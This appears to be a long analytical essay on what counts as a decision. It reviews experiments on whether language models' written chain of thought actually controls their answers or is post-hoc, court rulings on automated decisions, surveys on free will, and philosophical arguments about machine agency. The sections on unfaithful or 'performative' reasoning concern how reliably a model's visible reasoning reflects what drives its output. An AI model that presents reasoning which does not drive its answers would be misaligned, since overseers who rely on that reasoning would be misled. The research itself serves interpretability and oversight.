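Cox and colleagues treat removing the reasoning as the direct test, and conclude that most of these answers don't depend on it. But this test understates the dependence, because each question has only two possible answers. If a model has to guess on 40% of questions without its reasoning, half of its guesses will match its original answers by luck, so only 20% of its answers will change. The larger Gemma model changed 20% of its answers on logical deduction. In a separate test, its accuracy on this task was 89.6% with reasoning and 65.4% without.

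The results for anachronisms are the most informative. The probes predicted these answers almost perfectly, and the models could usually reach them without the written reasoning, yet misleading text changed more than half of them in every model. If the answers had already been fixed before the reasoning was written, the text shouldn't have changed so many of them. An early leaning towards one answer, which the model's own reasoning normally confirms, would explain both results.

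Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering equally far in random directions. Sometimes the model invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises stayed correct, as when one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues infer that steering can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But they concede that they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may only have biased the last few tokens.

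Some of the changes look more like damage to the model's reasoning than a different judgement. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers, another language model classified the reasoning behind 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

The same steering had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason. This was true even for anachronisms, where the probe still scored above 0.9. Cox and colleagues speculate that such models rely more on what they write. Another possible explanation is that this kind of steering doesn't work on GPT-OSS 20B. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the model out of their steering tests because its design calls for a different technique.

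### Decodable early or decided early

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) takes it as established that a model's activity encodes its answer before the reasoning starts. This doesn't show that the model has decided by then. Before Anna has thought about a job offer, a friend who knows her well might predict with 90% accuracy whether she will accept it. Likewise, if the written reasoning reverses a model's early leaning in one case out of ten, a probe that reads the leaning will predict the final answer correctly 90% of the time, even though the reasoning could have changthe answer in every case.

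A probe that predicts a model's choice may not be detecting the model's leaning towards that choice. Suppose half of all requests come with a suitable tool, and a model uses a tool for 95% of these and 5% of the others. A probe that detects only whether there is a suitable tool will predict the model's choice with 95% accuracy. The same problem arises with easy questions. A model nearly always answers them correctly, so a probe that detects the correct answer also predicts the model's answer. One remedy is to compare the probe with one given only the request, as researchers did with the box-pushing network. Another is to test the probe on requests that don't differ in whether a suitable tool is available or in their correct answer, but that lead to different choices.

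Probes that read a model's activity partway through its reasoning may also pick up the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on logic puzzles in which a model considers several candidates by name. They looked at the position just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one and went on to answer correctly. At these positions, they trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer.

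For the model Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. The final-answer probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the model's conclusion, and 85.7% one token before. This probe detected a weak signal for the final answer when Han and colleagues planted one in the model's activity, so its low accuracy earlier wasn't simply due to insensitivity.

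They found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The final answer was easier to read than the next option the model would mention. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed, so the reason is unclear. A probe can evidently read either the next word or a more lasting verdict, so we have to test which one it reads in each case.

Another way to test whether a model has decided early is to interrupt its reasoning and demand an answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) did this twice at each point, wording the demand differently each time. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but 16% of the time in the final third. A model that had already decided should give the same answer to both, so the interruption itself seems to have produced many of the early answers.

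Steering has a similar weakness, because it may create a choice instead of revealing one. Suppose a model uses a tool whenever the sum of its early leaning and its text's contribution is above zero. The leaning is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the contribution is independently spread evenly between −3 and 3. The model's action matches the text 11 times out of 12, so the text determines most choices. But if steering adds 4 to the leaning, the model always uses the tool, whatever it writes.

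The steering in these experiments was strong in this way. Adding the average difference once would shift the model's average activity before it doesn't use a tool to its average before it does. Esakkiraja and colleagues added at least four times that difference, with a maximum of 12 times in most tests and 30 times in the rest. The weakest steering changed between 3 and 29% of the choices of models that wrote out their reasoning. This suggests that differences of the normal size rarely determine the choice by themselves, although the network could also store a verdict in a form that this one direction doesn't capture.

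Removing a signal is a better test of what a model normally relies on than adding one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction associated with the answer from the activity of several models. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model on a logic test, where the removal changed whether the answer was correct 55% of the time. This suggests that the signal matters, but it doesn't show that the signal was present before the reasoning began.

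### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether a model needs its written reasoning seems to depend heavily on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions. They predicted the final answer from each stage of the reasoning in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer early, and by asking another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

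On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, whereas the reader became accurate only after more of the text had been written. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two benchmarks differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227.

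In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. The written comparison seems to have made no difference to the answer.

A question about the programming language Python went differently. The probe's confidence in one answer rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. That answer was right only for Python 2, but the question was about Python 3. At step 38 the text mentioned the difference between the versions, and the probe's reading switched along with the text. If the researchers had stopped a few steps earlier, they might have concluded that the model had already decided.

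Turning points like this one, which include reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking, were about twice as common in responses where the probe wasn't confident throughout (45 per 1,000 steps) as in those where it was (20). The hesitation in the text is therefore at least partly genuine. Boppana and colleagues couldn't establish whether it comes before or after the shift in the network's activity, because the order varied between models and test sets.

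The early part of a model's written reasoning may affect its answer even when the later part does not. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Cutting off the rest shortened the reasoning by up to 55% and had little effect on performance. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on hard test sets, 32 to 67% of the reasoning came after the answer had last changed. Despite the title, these answers were still changing after the reasoning had begun, so the early text could have helped settle them.

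In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K (school maths problems), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed the altered text more often where it was less accurate.

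Of the three tasks, the researchers had altered numbers only on GSM8K, so they also tested wording changes on GSM8K and number changes on hard multi-step arithmetic. The wording changes caused errors in 6.5% of continuations, whereas the number changes caused errors in 64.5%. The difficulty of the task therefore matters more than the type of change. Some of the errors on hard tasks may be mistakes the model would have made anyway, but the wrong continuations tended to repeat words from the altered step.

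Jia and Mu's conclusion that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks is too strong for GSM8K. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two Qwen 2.5 models got only 1.5% of GSM8K problems right when they had to answer without reasoning, and that the right answer emerged gradually as they worked through the steps. Those models clearly needed the written reasoning, and Gemma-2-9B probably did too. A model could correct an error in one step and still need the other steps to reach the answer.

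Models sometimes make such corrections without mentioning them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that this shows the answer came from computation beyond the written steps. The inference is fair for the corrected step, but the model may still rely on the rest of the text.

The hypothesis that a model needs the text only on hard tasks therefore needs a small change. The model probably needs the text only when it can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. It can usually answer a question that calls for a single fact without doing so, even if the fact is obscure, but it often can't work out a five-step sum that way, even if each step is simple.

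### Which steps carry weight

A chain of thought may contain some steps that affect the answer and others that don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, gave each step a *True-Thinking Score*. They altered the numbers in a step slightly, demanded an answer straight after it, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer changed. This is an average causal effect of the step. They measured it once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, and averaged the sizes of the two effects:

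score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.95 with a certain step intact and 0.93 when we alter that step. The step seems to have almost no effect. But if the earlier steps are wrong, the probability might be 0.40 with the step intact and 0.10 with it altered. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The second drop shows that the step can support the answer by itself, while the first is small because the other steps already support the answer.

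Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 (around a trillion parameters) and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron's performance, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

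The score probably underrates some steps. Because the researchers make the model answer immediately, a step such as "let me split the shape along the other diagonal" may score near zero even if it determines everything the model would have written next. Small changes to numbers can also look like typing errors, which a careful reader would ignore. In one example, the researchers changed a 1 to a 4 while the model was checking a trigonometry result it had already derived, and the model's confidence hardly moved.

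Zhao and colleagues put errors into a model's reasoning before a low-scoring check and picked out cases where the check was right but the model still gave the wrong answer. Steering the model along a direction that separates high-scoring from low-scoring steps corrected up to 51% of these answers. Whether the right conclusion in the text controlled the answer therefore depended on something in the network's activity.

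In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used a stricter test in which each change should produce one particular wrong answer. They made up facts about invented names and asked questions that required the model to follow a chain of two to six of these facts. If the text says the first link leads to Grunkum, the researchers can copy in activity from a run in which it led to someone else and work out in advance what the final answer should become.

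Qwen3-4B's answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases. Changing the activity at random positions had this effect in only 11.3% of cases, and changing it after the model had answered never did. Changing the underlying fact in the question worked 83% of the time, so the written steps affected the answer almost as much as the facts did. These results are good evidence that the written steps control the answer in this task.

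Editing the written name, instead of the activity behind it, changed the answer 88.2% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane think this overstates the text's influence, since the model may simply reread the altered transcript. But rereading is one way a text can control what a model does, so the higher figure seems just as relevant to the control requirement.

They also found that models don't always rely more on their written steps when questions are harder. Qwen3-4B relied on its steps about equally for short and long chains. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that controlled the answer fell from 68.4% on questions with two links to 29.7% on harder questions with six. A weak model may write steps that it can't use.

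How much a model depends on its written reasoning also varies with its training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the model Olmo-3 on addition. The versions differed in this dependence, although probes could read the carried digits about equally well in an earlier version and in the fully trained one. Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence about whether a model uses its written reasoning.

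Most of these experiments used fairly small models whose internal activity researchers can examine. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested some of the leading commercial models, without examining their internal activity, on questions about where objects are in a picture. After a model had correctly written down how two objects were placed, the researchers swapped the picture for one that contradicted the text. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered according to the new picture, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 answered according to what they had written. The last three ran with their reasoning mode switched off, whereas Claude and GPT reasoned again before answering, so the settings may explain the different results.

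### Comparison without words

Even if a model's text had no effect on what the model does, the model might still make decisions. If Robot 3 printed a paragraph about the scenery at every fork, the paragraph would not affect its wheels, but the robot would still compare the two travel times and take the faster road. Leela's chess network writes no text, yet it seems to respond to what would follow from different moves.

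The probes for tool use predict which action a model is likely to take, but they don't show whether it compares alternatives before it starts to write. It might weigh using the tool against asking for more information, or it might respond directly to a familiar kind of request. Only a test that changes the evaluation of one action and leaves the others unchanged, as with Robot 3's scores, could distinguish these possibilities.

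Written reasoning can also control an answer without comparing alternatives. When Qwen3-4B follows a chain of invented names, almost every written step affects the answer, but at each step the model is looking up the next link rather than choosing between options.

Part of Jia and Mu's experiment comes close to testing whether a chain of thought both compares alternatives and controls behaviour. One of their changes altered the written evaluation of one option by inserting a step that wrongly ruled out the correct answer. They report similar error rates for all their changes in wording, about 22% on MMLU and between 32 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. So in most cases Gemma-2-9B still chose the correct answer, even though its chain of thought had just ruled it out.

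## What courts and ordinary speakers count as a decision

Courts have to rule on whether anyone has made a decision without waiting for researchers to look inside a system. A tax bill or a driver's job may depend on the ruling. Court judgments are therefore good evidence of how people use the word "decision" when it matters, although each judge is also interpreting a particular law.

### A letter its sender hadn't read

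In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer who handled the request, put off answering, but agreed that Pintarich could pay the tax by the end of January. Celantano typed some details into a computer template, and the system produced and sent a letter he hadn't read. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it called a "payout figure" that included an estimate of the interest.

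Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. Taken at face value, the letter meant the office had given up about $318,000. But the office kept demanding the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of it. Pintarich argued that the office had already decided the matter in 2014 and couldn't decide it again.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion". Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he wasn't allowed to cancel more than $75,000, and had concluded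 only that Pintarich could have more time to pay.

The majority took its test from a 1999 case about a member of a refugee tribunal, who had signed his decision and handed it to the registry shortly before new submissions arrived. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind, so the court only had to settle whether his decision was final. The majority acknowledged this difference but saw no reason not to apply the test to Celantano.

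Justice Kerr, who dissented, accepted that officials generally reach a conclusion before they announce it. But he thought a court should ask whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practice, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was the officer responsible for the request, he had the authority to grant it, and Pintarich had no reason to suspect a mistake. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. If officials could disown such letters by saying that they had meant something else, nobody could safely rely on one. (A tax demand from a dog catcher would be different, since dog catchers have no power to issue one.)

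Kerr also worried that if every decision required a human mental process, a fully automated refusal might not be a decision unless a statute treated it as one. Australian government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and the Business Names Registration Act 2011 expressly let a computer program make decisions for an agency. The majority thought situations like Pintarich's were unlikely to arise often, but Kerr doubted this.

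The judges also discussed a 2015 case in which two organisers had each asked a local council for permission to hold a beach polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council gave one of them a permit, and a court held that it had thereby decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had considered refusing. If the council weighed the two applications against each other, the refusal fits the comparison requirement well. If it read only the successful one, then whether it decided to refuse the other is as doubtful as whether the diner who kept stalling decided to go without dinner. Kerr used the case to show that a decision needs no explicit mental engagement. The majority replied that its test was general and might not apply to every legal issue.

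The majority seems right about what Celantano decided. He did not decide to cancel the interest, just as someone who rings her aunt by sitting on her phone has not decided to ring her. The majority's test also overlaps with both requirements. An officer who considers whether to grant a request is normally comparing granting it with refusing it, and the test requires his outward act to express the conclusion he reaches.

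Kerr's argument about reliance is strong on a separate question, whether the tax office should have had to honour its letter. Pintarich's lawyers had based his whole case on the word "decision". At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to argue instead that the letter had created a contract, or that the office couldn't go back on a statement he had relied on. He did, but all three refused to let him add these arguments, because the office would have defended itself differently if he had raised them at the trial.

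### A credit score that counts as a decision

Five years later, Europe's highest court counted a program's output as a decision, although that output was only a number. A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

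Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the lender alone had made a decision, Article 22 would not have covered SCHUFA's scoring.

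In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score could itself be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble allows the term to include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court therefore read the term broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. Everyone accepted that the calculation was automated. Its effect was significant because, according to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

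The judges also had a practical reason for this reading. If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ would have had no right to ask SCHUFA for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The bank generally wouldn't have had that information, even if it owed it to her.

SCHUFA's program doesn't meet the comparison requirement, because it evaluates the borrower and doesn't compare actions that SCHUFA or the bank could take. It assigns her to a group of people with similar characteristics and uses their past behaviour to predict whether she will repay. The ruling depends much more on control, because it applies where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges used this reliance to show that the decision had a significant effect, not to show that a score can be a decision. But a score that every bank ignored would still fall outside Article 22.

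SCHUFA did the evaluation and the bank acted on it, much as an app compares routes and a driver follows its advice. The judges called SCHUFA's evaluation a decision, which was the part of the process OQ needed to find out about. A philosopher might say instead that SCHUFA and the bank made one decision between them.

A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores is limited evidence that the scores control a bank's decisions, because the bank might have refused many of those applicants anyway. Suppose a bank refuses 95 out of 100 applicants with low scores. If 90 of those 95 also earn too little to qualify under the bank's own rules, the scores changed the outcome for at most five people. To measure the scores' influence, we would have to show the bank the same applications with different scores. The judges in Luxembourg didn't have to examine this, because the German court's question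 already assumed that the lender relied heavily on the score.

### Reviewers who only approve

A company can avoid Article 22 by giving a person a real part in the decision. Under guidelines from European data protection regulators, quoted in Zwenneblog (2022), a decision doesn't rest solely on automated processing if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in making the final decision. The guidelines also require the review to be more than a symbolic gesture. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

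Drivers in Britain and Portugal relied on this test in a claim against Uber, which had closed their accounts for suspected fraud. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports Uber's defence that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated, and that Uber closed an account only if two members of the team agreed. The district court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

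In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding, in one of three linked judgments about Uber and a rival company, Ola. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the judges found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". A rule that two employees must agree formally gives each of them a veto, but the court based its decision on what the reviews amounted to in practice.

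A reviewer who clicks "approve" without opening the file hasn't deliberated. Another reviewer might read the file, conclude that the driver is innocent, and approve the closure anyway because her manager expects her to. Her deliberation is idle, which puts her in much the same position as Robot 4. The legal test treats both reviewers alike because neither one's judgement affects what happens to the driver.

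We can't identify such reviewers from how often they approve. If the software is right about 98% of the drivers it flags, a careful reviewer will approve about 98% of the closures, and one who approves everything will look almost the same. A company could tell them apart by adding 50 invented cases of plainly innocent drivers to the queue. If the careful reviewer rejects 45 of these, she has cut an innocent driver's chance of losing the account from 100% to 10%, at least in cases this clear, while the other reviewer has left it at 100%. This is the same kind of experiment as changing a robot's verdict to see whether its wheels move differently.

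The appeal judges applied Article 22 to more than account closures. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* lists assigning rides, rating drivers, and calculating prices and the probability of fraud among the automated decisions they recognised. Assigning a ride presumably involves choosing among several drivers. A fraud score, like a credit score, evaluates one person and needn't involve comparing options.

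The judges required the companies to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and, in aggregate, how much weight each factor had. But they limited this requirement to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and that the people affected then have just as much interest in an explanation. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. The objection is a good one because influence comes in degrees. If a reviewer changes one outcome in ten, the reviewer has a real effect, but the software still determines the other nine.

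The amounts at stake have grown. In August 2026, the French data protection authority, CNIL, announced in *Automated decisions* that its Dutch counterpart, working with CNIL, had fined Uber €824,990,000. The Dutch authority found that Uber had, without human intervention, temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. In a reply quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*, Uber said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent removal.

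A Dutch collective action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, may extend the argument to everyday management. The claimant, which represents drivers, alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically setting their pay and allocating rides.

### Newer laws

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Under the new wording, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

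The Act also relaxed the rule. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision and have a person intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A reviewer who merely approves a decision still doesn't count as meaningfully involved, but this matters less now that fully automated decisions are more often lawful.

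In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal doesn't define "decision", so the broad reading in the SCHUFA case would still matter.

Australia has approached the problem through disclosure. A 2024 amendment to its Privacy Act, which takes effect in December 2026, requires organisations to state in their privacy policies whether they use computer programs for decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty covers programs that make such decisions and programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making them, so an organisation can't avoid it by arguing that its software only produced a score. The amendment also describes programs as making decisions, which is in tension with the *Pintarich* majority's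 view that a decision requires a mental process. However, it concerns privacy policies and doesn't change when an official has validly used a power. In 2024 the Australian government also consulted on a framework for automated decisions by its own agencies, after a royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt-recovery scheme, recommended reform.

### When people think deliberation makes no difference

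Philosophers have surveyed ordinary speakers on a related question, whether people can act freely if everything has a prior cause. In *Surveying Freedom* (2005), Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris and colleagues asked students to imagine a supercomputer that can deduce the future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. Before a man called Jeremy is born, the computer works out that he will rob a bank at a particular time, and he does. Of the students who read this story, 76% said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will.

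Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got a very different answer in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007). They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including people's decisions, and 86% of participants said that no one there could be fully morally responsible. When they instead described a man in that universe who kills his family to be with his secretary, 72% said he was fully responsible.

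Nahmias and Dylan Murray suspected that many people who see a conflict between determinism and freedom have misunderstood determinism. They may think it means that events bypass a person's deliberation, so that she would do the same thing whatever she thought or wanted. But determinism doesn't imply that deliberation has no effect on what people do.

Nahmias and Murray (2010), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, gave each of 249 people one of several descriptions of a deterministic universe. Participants then rated statements about free will and responsibility, and statements about bypassing, such as that a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up being caused to do. The more strongly participants agreed with the bypassing statements, the less freedom and responsibility they tended to attribute to people in that universe, with a correlation of −0.73, which is very strong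 for a survey.

A correlation can't show which belief came first. In *The Lesson of Bypassing*, David Rose and Shaun Nichols (2013) used a statistical method for comparing causal explanations. They concluded that people first judge that nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible, and that this leads them to say that decisions there have no effect, which is the reverse of the order Nahmias and Murray proposed. The statement's wording may also have led more people to agree with it. "What they end up being caused to do" sounds like something that happens to a person against her will, and someone might accept the statement only because the causes of an act go back further than the decision.

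Even if Nahmias and Murray are right, their result supports a control requirement for freedom and responsibility rather than for decisions. Their statement about bypassing seems to count against a control requirement for decisions, because it refers to *decisions* that have no effect on what a person does. But participants could agree with it without finding it contradictory if they had in mind cases like Benny's, in which only the outward act fails. We would learn more by asking them whether a person had decided if her verdict didn't even affect what she set out to do.

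### Whether people credit robots with choices

In *Constrained Choice* (2021), Teresa Flanagan, Joshua Rottman and Lauren Howard asked adults and children aged five to seven about the choices of a humanoid robot and a human child. In morally neutral cases, the children attributed about as much free choice to the robot as to the human child, whereas adults attributed more to the human child. In morally significant cases, both age groups thought the robot was more constrained than the human child.

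The participants' answers are hard to interpret. Someone who says that a robot could have done something else might mean that it represented another option, that nothing was blocking its way, or that a different program would have moved it differently. Morality influenced the answers, which suggests that people weren't judging only how the robot selects its actions, since a robot could compare two harmless games in the same way as it compares helping someone with hurting them. They may have assumed that its designers had forbidden it to do harm, in which case their answers were sensible.

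Adults don't commit to describing robots in mental terms. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed 106 people short picture stories about the robot iCub. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of what iCub did and one that referred to its wishes or beliefs. The average rating was about 41 on a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental).

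How a machine is described can also matter. In *AI in the Sky*, Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz (2019) told people about a missile strike that might kill a child but prevent a terrorist attack. An AI system, an autonomous drone or a human pilot had to choose whether to carry it out. About 72% of participants were willing to judge the AI's conduct morally, but only 51% were willing to judge the drone's. This finding concerns blame and moral norms, and does not directly address deciding. Since both machines faced the same choice, the label may have led people to imagine different machinery inside, though the story included nothing that would show whether they were right.

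If we explained the wiring of the four delivery robots to people and surveyed them, we would learn whether they use "decision" for a table lookup or for a log entry that never affects the wheels. We would still need the engineer to tell us how the robots are wired.

Legal usage has the same limit. If tax offices in Germany and Australia installed identical programs that refused requests to cancel interest without human involvement, the German refusal would be a decision under Article 22, as long as it significantly affected the taxpayer. The Australian refusal would not be a decision under the *Pintarich* majority's test, unless a statute treated it as the agency's decision. The judges could agree on how the programs work and still give different answers, because Article 22 protects people from the effects of automation, whereas the Australian court was asking whether an official had already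 used a power.

Uber and the Dutch regulator disagree about whether a person reviewed the cases in which Uber permanently removed drivers. Defining "decision" can't settle this factual question, which requires evidence about what the staff did and whether drivers kept their accounts when a reviewer thought they should.

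## What the two requirements imply for machine agents

The philosopher List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that some AI systems may have free will in a practical sense. The engineer Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models do not have free will, because drawing words at random from a learned distribution is not choosing. They disagree partly about what choosing requires and partly about how to tell whether a machine does it.

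### When treating a system as an agent explains it best

Christian List sets three conditions for free will. An agent must pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must sometimes have more than one course of action open to it, and those states must make the difference to what it does. To test whether a machine meets these conditions, List asks whether treating it as such an agent explains its behaviour better. The idea comes from Dennett, who held that anything we can usefully predict in this way is an agent by definition. List needs only the weaker claim that a good explanation of this kind is evidence that the machine meets the conditions, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive.

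The second condition follows closely from the first. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for a party assumes that the voter evaluated several available parties and chose on that basis. This assumption is close to the comparison requirement, but List allows the evaluation to be anything from slow deliberation to instinct. An observer could therefore explain Robot 2, with a complete table, in the same terms as Robot 3, although Robot 2 evaluates nothing at the fork.

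List also replies to the objection that a computer's program fixes everything it does. The exact state of a machine's circuits may allow only one next step, but a description of its beliefs and goals leaves out most of that detail and may allow several. If all we know about Robot 3 is that it wants to arrive early and expects both roads to take 14 minutes, it could take either, even though the order of the roads in its memory determines which one it picks. The choice can also be predictable, just as List still chooses a soft drink when his friends know he will order one.

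Under List's test, an agent controls its behaviour if it would have acted differently without the intention it had, and would act the same way in similar circumstances with that intention. The first condition gives the wrong answer for Robot 3 with a backup controller, because the robot goes down B whatever its verdict. But List says that we should hold other things fixed, so he could probably accept the remedy of keeping the backup idle.

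Chess computers are a harder case for List. A simple program that considers every legal move and plays the one with the highest score seems to meet all three conditions. List denies that it has free will, because we could describe it equally well as a machine that follows a rule from one position to the next, without mentioning choice. He says the same of a thermostat. In his view, an AI system would have free will if it were so complex that we could no longer practicably explain it without mentioning beliefs and goals.

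I don't think this answer works. Nobody could write out the chess program's rule for every position, and the short way to state the rule is that the program plays the move with the highest score. (List acknowledges in a footnote that someone might raise this kind of objection.) His test also depends on which explanations people can manage. If researchers learned to explain a complex network neuron by neuron, the network might no longer pass, even though it hadn't changed. List could reply that explanations are only evidence. But then the chess program's code is better evidence, and it shows that the program compares moves and plays the one that scores highest.

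### Keshet's argument

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, starts from moral responsibility. His argument has four premises:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does is morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to treat its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
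4. Language models have no such states and can't treat their outputs as their own.

Keshet concludes that language models are not responsible for what they write. To explain the second premise, he contrasts a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't with a thermometer that shows 22°C in an 18°C room. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer has malfunctioned without making a mistake, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. He thinks a language model's words have meaning only in the way the thermometer's reading does, since the model has learned statistical patterns among tokens.

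A model may give different answers to the same question because a program samples each token at random from the probabilities the network produces. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author, and he is clearly right. A robot that tossed a coin at the fork would be less predictable than Robot 3 but no closer to deciding.

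He then extends the argument to systems that generate several candidate answers and search among them. These systems typically select by likelihood, by how often an answer recurs, or by a score that somebody else has defined. According to Keshet, none of this amounts to recognising reasons as reasons. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the systems make no decisions. Suppose a program has a model write five delivery plans, simulates each and carries out the fastest. The program compares the plans by their consequences, and the comparison determines what it does. Robot 3 doesn't recognise minutes as reasons either, and its engineer defined the standard. A program that carries out whichever of the five plans turns up most often is different, because how often a plan turns up is not a consequence of carrying it out.

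Keshet considers several objections. One is that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. He replies that playing the role doesn't make the state meaningful to the system. Another is that free will needs only responsiveness to reasons, which he says models also lack. A model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two.

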